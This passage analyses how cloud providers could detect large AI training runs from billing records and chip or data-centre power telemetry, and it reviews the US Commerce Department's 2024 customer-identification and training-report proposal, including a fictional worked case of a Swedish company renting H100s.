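*Governing Through the Cloud* groups the available information by how closely a provider has to look at the customer's work. The table follows that grouping, which draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
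| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip is, how fast it reads its memory | Some providers do |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, because the provider creates them. The provider also knows the network layout, which limits which servers could be working on the same job. It meters the data entering and leaving the cluster as well.

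What a provider can measure on a server depends on what the customer rents. On a virtual machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can read the chips' built-in counters. On a bare-metal server, the customer may control the whole operating system, so the provider may have to rely on power and network measurements taken from outside. This limitation matters because customers often rent large training clusters as bare metal.

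### The rhythm of a training run

In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeat the same cycle:

1. Each chip takes its share of the data and performs the forward and backward passes. This is mostly arithmetic, and the chip draws close to its maximum power.
2. The chips exchange their results over the network and combine them into one correction to the weights. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, and power draw falls.
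3. The software updates the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it also draws less power than the arithmetic.

The cycle then starts again with new data. At longer intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume after a failure. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists these saves among the causes of brief dips in power. Each save also sends a burst of data from many servers at once to the provider's storage system.

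Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the high-power phase at 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. The length of the cycle varies much more. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements from large H100 jobs in which each cycle lasted from one second to tens of seconds.

According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training clusters, an H100's power draw can drop by 80 per cent when it stops computing to communicate, and a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Other jobs have smaller swings because developers try to keep the chips computing while they communicate.

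Inference lacks the shared rhythm of training. Requests arrive at irregular times, and a company with many users runs many independent copies of its model, each on a small group of chips. Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Data flows constantly to and from users, whereas a pre-training run can continue for weeks with little outside traffic.

Scientific computing resembles AI training more closely. A climate simulation also synchronises many chips, exchanges results regularly and saves its progress. But it usually needs longer number formats than AI training does, and each chip mostly exchanges data with the few chips that handle neighbouring regions, whereas training must combine results from all the chips.

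### From billing records to classification

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers start with the information that is easiest to collect and look more closely only at the customers who remain. The provider first works out which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. It then asks customers who rent those configurations to declare what they are using them for. Finally, it runs an automated classifier on its cluster and server measurements, and investigates if the result is uncertain or conflicts with the declaration. To build the classifier, the provider needs labelled examples of training and other work on each configuration, and providers with similar hardware could pool their examples.

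A cloud provider can rule out most customers from billing records alone. Even at full 8-bit speed, 10^25 operations take at least 1.4 million H100-hours, so a customer who rents 2,000 H100s for three weeks, or about a million chip-hours, can't have reached 10^25. For a threshold of 10^26, the minimum is 14 million H100-hours. The provider should add up each customer's chip-hours over several months instead of checking each job separately, because developers routinely stop a run and restart it.

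If a customer declares what a job is, the classifier only has to test whether the measurements fit that description, which is easier than identifying an unknown job. A false declaration also gives the provider a clearer reason to act than an odd pattern of power use would.

### The 95 per cent figure

Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) achieved an accuracy of 95 per cent on a task other than detecting training, but later papers cite the figure as evidence that providers can detect training. Ansari, for example, describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training".

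Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published measurements from 3,430 labelled jobs on MIT's cluster, all of them AI training. The challenge was to tell which of 26 neural-network designs a job was training, using about a minute of readings of chip use, memory, temperature and power. Their best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95 per cent by summarising each job from start to finish.

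These classifiers were never tested on inference or climate simulations, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could tell training from either. Their accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. Some jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records. Weiss and colleagues don't mention keeping records from the same job together when they split the data, so some test records may have been nearly identical to records the classifiers had learned from.

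Most of the classifiers in Tang and colleagues' MIT work did worst on the first minute of a job, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every model. So a provider should wait until a job is past its start-up phase before trying to classify it.

### Telling training from other work

Two studies tested the distinction that a reporting rule needs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables.

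| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Nine readings per chip, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | Electric current, ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips at a time | One H200 |
| Examples | 93 training, 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads | 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads |
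| Classes | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% on models the classifier had not seen |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can first separate AI jobs from other jobs, and then training from other AI work. The second step uses changes in power and memory use over time and ignores their absolute levels. Levels alone would be a poor guide, because 101 of the 286 non-training AI configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tried had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic that was typical of training.

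The 98.2 per cent figure refers to 30-second windows. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest. The test windows came from separate runs, but the classifier could have learned from other runs of the same workload. An early version averaged 97.6 per cent when one ordinary workload at a time was left out of the data it learned from, which is a better guide to how it would handle a new customer's software. The method also transferred well to new hardware, with at least 99 per cent accuracy on each chip model after learning only from the other eight.

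Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update was the most recognisable part of training, because it is quieter than the forward and backward passes before it. They set up their jobs so that every five-second training trace contained at least one complete update. If each cycle of a large run took 20 seconds, a five-second trace would often contain no update, so a provider would need to record for longer.

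Both studies also tested training jobs disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught most previously unseen kinds of disguise, but fewer than half of the jobs in the hardest group. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 per cent of jobs disguised by three of the four methods they tried. It caught between 48 and 88 per cent of jobs disguised by the fourth, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for the update's signature. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. However, a classifier's performance against known disguises is weak evidence of how it will perform against new ones.

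*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for an inspector who trusts neither the computer nor the chip inside it. In one, the inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, since a chip busy with something else responds more slowly. In another, the inspector stores 60 gigabytes of known data in the chip's memory and later asks for a calculation on it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. On an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect.

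These tests show whether a chip is busy or its memory is in use, but not whether the chip is being used to train a model. The competing jobs in the experiments were mostly language models running inference. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. The memory test also uses three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A cloud provider gains little from these tests because it owns the chips and can usually see when they are busy.

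### From one chip to thousands

A reportable run would use thousands of chips, far more than any of these experiments, and detection should be easier at that scale. When N chips raise and lower their power in step, as in training, the total swing is N times that of one chip, whereas the total of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the synchronised swing grows 10,000-fold and independent fluctuations grow 100-fold, so training stands out from that background 100 times more clearly.

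The cycle is hard to detect on a single chip, because a chip working alone never has to stop and wait for others. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari also found that disguised training was easier to detect on several chips than on one.

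Kimpson and colleagues then tested detection from the power draw of an entire data centre. Their method looks for a steady rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a main training run. The method needs only two readings a second. It also caught most disguised runs over a full day. The most effective disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small model to the same standard.

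However, that study simulated all of its power data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the inference part is the study's own design and hasn't been checked against a real data centre. The study also assumed that one job accounted for 90 per cent of the peak AI power. A cloud data centre may have hundreds of customers, so a provider should measure the racks that each large customer rents instead of the whole building.

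The search covers rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Some of the large H100 jobs described above take tens of seconds to repeat, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. A provider could probably fix this by watching for longer and searching for slower rhythms, since a reportable run lasts for weeks.

There is some evidence from real power grids that the rhythm of a data centre's power use can be visible from outside, though it can also be misread. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, that showed a pattern in a data centre's load repeating about 0.4 times a second. Observers at first mistook the pattern for a stability problem on the grid. Kimpson and colleagues list several things other than training that could set off their detector, including inference on large batches of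 stored requests, servers that only process incoming prompts, and the chips' own power controls.

Equipment that protects the grid can also hide the signal. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns sudden swings in power into gradual changes over tens of seconds. A meter outside the building would then miss most of the rhythm. A provider can avoid this by measuring power on the chips' side of the equipment.

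A provider with several data centres can also compare their power use. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a job that runs in step across several sites gives them all the same power rhythm. Comparing sites could therefore reveal a training run that looks too small to stand out at any one of them. The match would be weaker if the developer had designed the run so that the sites exchanged results only occasionally.

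Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap in the evidence, because neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list it among their training jobs. A classifier may mislabel the step in which the model generates attempts as inference, and recognise only the step in which it learns from them as training. A provider that counted only the hours labelled as training would then underestimate how much computing power the run used.

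The chip studies also used only Nvidia hardware, although Google and Amazon rent out chips of their own design. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often detecting training from power use produces false alarms. False-alarm rates are now available for one chip and for a simulated data centre, but no known study has measured the rate across a real cloud provider's customers.

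### Rare runs and false alarms

Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 are reportable training runs. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the reportable runs and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other jobs, rates close to those that Rahman and Tajdari measured. On average, the detector flags 19.8 of the 20 reportable runs and 299.4 of the 9,980 other jobs. Only about 20 of the roughly 319 flagged jobs, or 6 per cent, are therefore reportable.

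In general, for n jobs with r reportable runs, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

share of flagged jobs that are real = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (n − r))

The result is poor because n is so much larger than r. The provider can improve it by using billing records to remove customers who used too few chip-hours for a reportable run. The next table assumes that this never removes a customer with a reportable run.

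| Jobs left after the size filter | False alarms | Total flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no filter) | 299 | 319 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 49 | 40% |
| 200 | 5 | 25 | 79% |

Once the filter has cut the list to 200 jobs, the provider could ask every customer for a declaration and use the classifier only to check the answers. The filter reduces false alarms more than any likely improvement in the classifier would. Without it, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent for even half of the flags to be correct.

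It would also take a lot of data to show that a classifier had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari made 537 runs of inference and non-AI workloads. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a provider would expect about one false alarm in 537 jobs, too few to distinguish that rate from one several times higher.

The example understates the number of flagged jobs because it treats every job that isn't reportable as something other than training, when many would be training runs below the threshold. If there were 3,000 of these, the detector would correctly label nearly all of them as training, and the provider would have about 3,200 flagged jobs instead of 319. The size filter removes most of these too. For those that remain, the provider still has to estimate the number of operations from the hardware.

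The example also uses a false-alarm rate for whole jobs, whereas Rahman and Tajdari measured theirs on 30-second windows. An hour contains 120 such windows, so a provider that flagged a job after a single positive window would flag 97 per cent of ordinary jobs within an hour, if errors were independent. The provider therefore needs a rule that combines evidence from multiple windows. Kimpson and colleagues used a rule that accumulates evidence over time, and it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

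Combining time windows works less well if their errors are not independent. An inference service that resembles training will probably do so all day, so watching it for longer may only make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. The provider would have to ask the customer about the workload or examine a different measurement, such as external network traffic.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. This is a strong argument against sending a classifier's output straight to the government, but a weaker one against using it to decide which customers to question. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training instead of a yes or no, so a provider can choose the threshold for flagging a workload. A higher threshold results in fewer false alarms but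 more missed training runs.

### Confidentiality

Reading the customer's code would settle many doubtful cases, but providers promise not to do this without permission, except to keep the cluster working or comply with the law. This promise matters to AI developers, whose code and weights may be worth billions of dollars. Some developers also use a trusted execution environment, a mode on recent chips that shields code and data even from the company that runs the machine. The provider can still record how many hours these customers use the chips and how much power the chips draw.

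Telemetry raises privacy problems. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. But the MIT classifiers used much the same readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to identify which of 26 network designs a customer was training. The 95 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that telemetry can expose a customer's secrets than that it can detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover a model's weights or reconstruct users' text.

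A provider can reduce the risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. For a reporting rule, the provider could also keep only the classification and delete the raw readings, although this would make a disputed report harder to check.

Trusted execution environments might eventually let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest. For example, the chip could sign a statement that a run used a particular dataset or a certain number of operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes this as promising but notes that nobody has fully tested it in commercial use. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical, and note that researchers have already broken the protection on several of these systems.

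### What the model is learning

Two customers could each train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one using records of customer-service calls and the other using descriptions of software flaws and programs that exploit them. Each run would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. If the customers used the same software and hardware, the chips would multiply matrices of the same size in the same order, exchange the same amount of data and save checkpoints of the same size, so the provider's measurements would be practically identical.

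Reinforcement learning might leave a few more traces. A model that learns to break into computers needs simulated computers to attack, and the customer might rent thousands of ordinary servers to run them. But models that learn to write and test software, or to defend a network, need similar servers.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats two questions as unsolved: whether a provider's data can reliably show that a training run exceeds a threshold, and whether it can show that an inference job involves malicious cyber activity. Work in 2026 has made good progress on recognising training, which is part of the first question, but almost none on determining what a model learns. Even proof of which dataset a customer used would not show whether the customer had a malicious purpose, because a company that wants to repair software flaws may train its model on the same examples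 as one that wants to exploit them.

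## Identifying the customer and filing the report

A cloud provider's measurements can't show why a customer is training a model, so the 2024 proposal also relied on identifying the customer. A compliance officer would have had to check the customer's identity, decide whether its project was a reportable training run and, if so, file a report on time. Much of the opposition to the proposal arose because almost every new account would have needed an identity check, while only a few very large customers would ever have led to a report.

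### Establishing who the customer is

Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program, with procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief" about each customer's true identity. The provider would first have determined whether the customer was a US person. The Department of Commerce defined US persons to include citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the other duties would not have applied to the account.

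A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. BIS asked the public how to define substantial control. The definition matters because if a company has five equal owners, none of them reaches 25 per cent, and the provider would have to work out who really runs it.

For a foreign customer or owner, the provider would have to collect:

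- the full legal name, or every name under which a business operates
- the address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus the country of incorporation for a company
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses that the customer uses to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

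The provider could verify these details with documents, by other methods, or both. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. If the provider couldn't verify a customer, its procedures had to explain when it would refuse the account, restrict and monitor it, or close it. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Once a year it would certify the programme to the Department and describe the tools it used to detect large training runs.

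A provider could be exempt from the identity checks if the Secretary of Commerce found that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The exemption did not cover training reports, so an exempt provider might still have had to report a customer's owners, even though it had never had a duty to find out who they were. In practice, it would have needed to check its largest AI customers anyway.

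### Deciding what the provider knows

A provider had to report a covered transaction when it had "knowledge" of it. The definition, which BIS took from export-control law, covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability. BIS would infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. A provider that billed a foreign AI company for 50,000 chips therefore could not avoid the reporting requirement by never asking what they were for.

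A transaction was covered if it was made by or for a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Proposed deals also counted as transactions. A provider would therefore have to report when it was aware of a high probability that a deal, even an unsigned one, could lead to a covered run. Almost any large contract with a foreign AI developer might qualify.

The Department's own examples are clearer:

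- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The planned model is below the technical conditions, but changes during training, or new findings about its abilities, give the US company reason to believe that it will meet them. The deal becomes reportable at that point.
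- A US company trains a covered model for a foreign company on machines in somebody else's building. The company that trains the model has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

The example about credits makes clear that providing them counts as selling computing power, where a provider might otherwise treat them as finance. The example of the growing run shows that an officer has to keep the file open after the customer signs the contract.

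In two of these examples, though, the US company does the training itself, and the other two don't explain how the company would learn what the customer plans to train. A company that only rents out machines may not know. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, argued that providers have no way to monitor what customers run. It asked for a safe harbour, so that a provider relying on the customer's own certification would not break the rule. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) said providers can't see a customer's model or training practices, but accepted that they can see how much computing capacity the customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure.

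CTA's description fits the evidence better, since billing records alone can rule out most customers. A certification would still be useful, because an honest customer knows far more about its run than the provider does. But an unconditional safe harbour would let a dishonest customer avoid being reported by making a false declaration. A better safe harbour would protect the provider only if the customer's declaration was consistent with the chip-hours on its bill.

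### Deadlines and contents

All the deadlines were in calendar days.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A covered transaction occurs, or the provider learns of one | Provider reports to the Department within 15 days |
| A covered transaction occurs through a foreign reseller | Reseller reports to the US provider within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it; provider reports to the Department within 30 days of the transaction |
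| The Department asks for more information | Provider answers within 15 days |
| The provider learns that a report was inaccurate | Provider corrects it within 15 days |

The 30-day limit for resellers starts on the date of the transaction, even if nobody recognised it as reportable at the time. If a reseller discovered a covered run on day 40, it would still have 15 days to tell the US provider, but the provider would already be late. This is probably a drafting mistake.

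The report would repeat most of the identity details and add the following information about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip (the draft's wording is garbled, but this is the likely meaning)
- policies for storing the model's weights securely and controlling access to them
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or did other serious damage

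The form had no questions about what the model would learn, what it was for or whether anyone had tested its hacking ability. BIS could request more information about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. Whoever filed the report had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete", even though it included an estimate and a forecast.

### An invented transaction

Suppose the final rule had used a threshold of 10^26 operations, counted every stage of training and dropped the cluster condition. On 1 March, Norrvik, a fictional Swedish AI company, agrees to rent 16,000 H100s in Texas for 90 days from 1 April. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, the contract is worth about $62 million.

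The compliance officer starts by identifying Norrvik's beneficial owners. The founder, who holds 45 per cent, is one. A Luxembourg holding company has 30 per cent, and employees share the rest in stakes too small to count. Only individuals can be beneficial owners, so the officer has to find out who is behind the holding company. Norrvik names one person and sends a copy of a share register, but the provider has no easy way to check whether that person holds the shares for somebody else.

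The officer then estimates the size of the run. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Norrvik says it plans to use 4 × 10^25, which is believable and implies a utilisation of 33 per cent. To reach 10^26, it would need 81 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 41 per cent of the 8-bit peak, more than twice the share of 8-bit peak that DeepSeek reached with V3. The officer saves the calculation and does not file a report.

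On 20 May, Norrvik extends the contract by 110 days, until 17 October, to continue with reinforcement learning. If the chips keep running at 40 per cent utilisation, the total will be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. The total will fall below the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^25, if utilisation is only 20 per cent during reinforcement learning. The provider can't know the total until the work is done, but the extended deal "could result" in a covered run, so the officer decides to report it by 4 June.

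| Item in the report | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Norrvik, Sweden | Company documents |
| Beneficial owners | The founder and the person named behind the holding company | Norrvik's documents, which the provider can only partly check |
| Estimated operations | 7.9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | The provider's chip-hours and an assumed utilisation |
| Dates | 1 April to 17 October | The contract |
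| Chip | Nvidia H100 | The provider's inventory |
| Protection of weights | Norrvik's security policy | Norrvik's statement |
| Incidents in the past four years | None declared | Norrvik's statement |

The provider can confirm the chips, the hours and the contract, but it must rely on the customer for the security policy and the history of incidents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other trade associations told the Department that providers do not readily have this information (CCIA, 2024). CTA expected customers to refuse to share it. A provider could make disclosure a condition of a $62 million contract, but it would still have little ability to verify the answers.

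The officer also doesn't know whether Norrvik is teaching its model to repair software or to break into it, whether the company started from weights it had trained elsewhere, or whether another part of the run is in another company's data centre. If the Department asks on 20 June what the reinforcement learning is for, the provider has until 5 July to reply and can only pass the question on to Norrvik.

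The penalties would encourage the officer to report doubtful cases, because the proposal set penalties for failing to file but none for an honest but unnecessary report. If the provider failed to file, it could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The extended contract is worth about $138 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $276 million. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

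### Resellers and foreign subsidiaries

If Norrvik rented through a reseller, the American provider's records might show only the reseller's name. The proposal treated US resellers as providers, with the same duties. It could not regulate foreign resellers as directly, so it made their American suppliers require identity checks and training reports from them. If a foreign reseller broke the training-report rules and did not correct the violation, the supplier had to suspend its service. If the reseller failed to correct problems with its identity checks, the supplier had to end the relationship within 30 days.

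This gives a reseller a strong reason to comply if it depends on American machines. It also requires the reseller to give sensitive information to a potential competitor. According to i2Coalition, resellers guard their customer lists because the company that owns the infrastructure could use them to take those customers. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were because providers treat that information as confidential. For its cost estimates, it assumed that roughly half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller.

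A reseller's customer may also be a reseller. The company at the end of such a chain has no contract with the American provider, and the proposed text does not make clear who would have to obtain its reports.

BIS deliberately excluded foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider, after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order. A foreign branch of an American company would still count because, unlike a separately incorporated subsidiary, it is legally part of that company. If Norrvik moved its run from Texas to machines that the provider's Irish subsidiary owned and operated in Dublin, nobody would have to report it. If the subsidiary instead sold Norrvik capacity in the Texas data centre, it would probably count as a foreign reseller.

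### Runs divided among accounts or providers

A customer with several accounts at one provider might look like several smaller customers. The provider can add up their chip-hours if it notices that the accounts share an owner, a payment source or an IP address. This is one of the better arguments for collecting those details from large customers.

No provider can add up the computing a customer uses through accounts at other companies, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations divided equally among three providers would stay below the threshold at each. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned BIS about this. The proposal did not require providers to report part of a run.

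If providers also reported smaller amounts of computing, the government could add up the parts of a run that a customer had divided among them. When a customer divides a run among n providers, at least one of them must perform 1/n of it or more. BIS believed that four large companies dominated the American market. If each had to report any foreign AI customer that reached a quarter of the threshold, a covered run divided among those four would produce at least one notice. Officials could then ask the other three about the same customer. However, the government would receive many notices about runs that never come near the full threshold. The method would fail if the customer used many smaller providers, or if it signed each contract through a different company and the identity checks did not reveal the common owner.

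Providers could also pool the information themselves. The proposal encouraged them to join a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", which means analysing combined records without revealing whose they are. Joining would have helped a provider seeking an exemption from the identity checks. BIS intended the consortium to detect abuse, but similar methods could add up a customer's chip-hours across several companies. Membership would have been voluntary, though, and providers have little reason to share data about their best customers with competitors, so reporting to the government looks more practical.

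### Disputed costs

The Department estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. BIS allowed an average of 20 minutes to identify a customer and keep the records, and another 20 minutes to report a training run. The reporting estimate is far too low for a case like Norrvik's, since an officer could hardly read the customer's security policy in that time.

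BIS allowed more time for its own staff, assuming that two officials would each spend ten hours reviewing a notification, at $102.30 an hour. For 500 notifications, that comes to about $1.02 million, but BIS gave the total as $409,200.

i2Coalition called the Department's figures unrealistic. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review, compared with the Department's $39 and 20 minutes. Banks are an imperfect comparison because they also have to look for money laundering, and the days presumably include a lot of waiting. A more relevant figure came from one of the group's own members, which estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks.

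These costs come almost entirely from ordinary accounts. Even a $4,500 review is less than 0.01 per cent of the value of Norrvik's first contract, but it would be absurd for a customer who rents a small server for $10 a month. The proposal received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump, and several large companies and trade groups asked for a narrower rule. Microsoft wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). According to Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, BSA, a software industry group, wanted lower costs and a closer focus on foreign ownership, and Amazon Web Services raised security concerns.

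Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the same month as Biden's 2023 order. Providers would check the identities only of customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would set with industry and revise as technology changed. They would keep records on those customers and report high-risk ones. The US government would encourage other countries to adopt matching rules. Egan and Heim argued that oversight of rented computing can be more precise than restrictions on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

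Their scheme is much better than universal identity checks for finding large training runs. CCIA and the other associations asked the Department to split the proposal in two so that it could reconsider the AI reports separately. Feldgoise and Dohmen also wanted to split it, but they would have introduced the general identity checks first and delayed AI reporting until allies had similar rules. If the main concern is training runs, it makes more sense to start with AI reporting, because checking 50 very large customers thoroughly costs a provider less than checking 50,000 small ones badly.

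### Privacy and the identity checks

The checks would also have affected Americans. As ITIF pointed out, a foreign customer could avoid them by claiming to be American, so the provider would have to ask Americans for proof as well. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) noted that a driving licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one. That leaves documents such as a passport or a green card. CDT warned that storing these documents would attract hackers and could endanger journalists and dissidents. It wanted providers to destroy the documents of US persons promptly after checking them. *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), by the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, also called the checks a threat to free speech.

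BIS had anticipated some of this. It left out national identification numbers and required providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed them. It also asked whether providers should have to delete data about US persons. But it defended the two-year retention period for foreign customers, arguing that investigators might need the records after an attack.

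The loss of privacy is harder to justify if the checks don't stop attackers. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded in September 2023 that identity checks of this kind were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure, and i2Coalition quoted this finding at length. ITIF listed ways to evade the checks, including stolen identities, shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market. These objections are weaker for a customer that needs 16,000 chips for months, although such a customer could still use a shell company to hide its real owner.

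### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The reports had a more serious legal problem. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers computer storage or processing to the public generally can't give the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Exceptions include the customer's consent and an emergency that threatens someone's life. The proposal would have required cloud companies to send names, addresses and payment details to the Department without any of these. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the proposal appears to contradict the Act. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the US intelligence agencies.

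The Department's authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a more general law from the 1970s. Salgado and Litt argued that neither this act nor any executive order or regulation can override the later, more specific privacy law. CDT reached the same conclusion about the training reports but thought the requirement to keep records was legal. CTA added that the duty to log IP addresses might force providers to conduct surveillance that needs a court order.

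BIS responded to comments about European and Californian privacy law by writing that the proposal was consistent with "national and international obligations", but it did not mention the Stored Communications Act. This omission is serious because the reports would be useless without the information that the Act appears to protect.

Congress could solve the problem by adding an exception to the Act. The Department could also try to rely on consent by having providers include permission to report in their contracts. CDT said that the consent exception did not apply, and a court might doubt that consent is real when the government requires it. The argument for consent would be stronger for a company whose lawyers negotiate a large contract than for someone who clicks through a web host's terms. CDT suggested dropping the reports or limiting them to providers that the Act does not cover.

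### Foreign customers and allied governments

ITIF expected law-abiding foreign customers to move to non-American providers, partly because companies do not want the US government to know how they develop AI. It compared the proposal with the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data held abroad that European governments have used to justify restricting US cloud companies. CTA feared that other governments would demand the same reports about American AI developers that rent machines overseas.

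It is hard to say how much business American companies would have lost. A customer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has fewer alternatives than one that needs a web server, but it also has more trade secrets to protect. CCIA and the other associations suggested limiting the reports to customers from "countries of concern". That would reassure allies, but it would make the ownership checks even more important, because a company from a listed country could rent through a firm registered elsewhere. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also depends on knowing who the customer's ultimate parent is.

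Feldgoise and Dohmen's proposal to wait for allies would address the problem more directly, since a customer gains little by moving to a provider that has to file the same report. But waiting could postpone American reporting indefinitely. Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought BIS would struggle to persuade other governments until it explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use.

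### What a report would have let the government do

A report would have given officials a name and the run's rough size and expected completion date while the run was still in progress. They could ask the provider further questions, audit its procedures and recommend measures to reduce the risk. The Department could also open a review under its existing power to block certain technology transactions, although that power has its own conditions.

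The Secretary could not have stopped a run because of its size alone. Under the proposal, the Secretary could use two "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or whole countries. To use one against a foreign company, the Secretary needed reasonable grounds to find that the company had a pattern of obtaining US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying services that others used for it. The proposal defined malicious activity as an attempt to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, and training a large model is not such an attempt. Norrvik could therefore train a model with exceptional hacking skills, and the Secretary would have no grounds for a special measure until somebody used US cloud services to attack.

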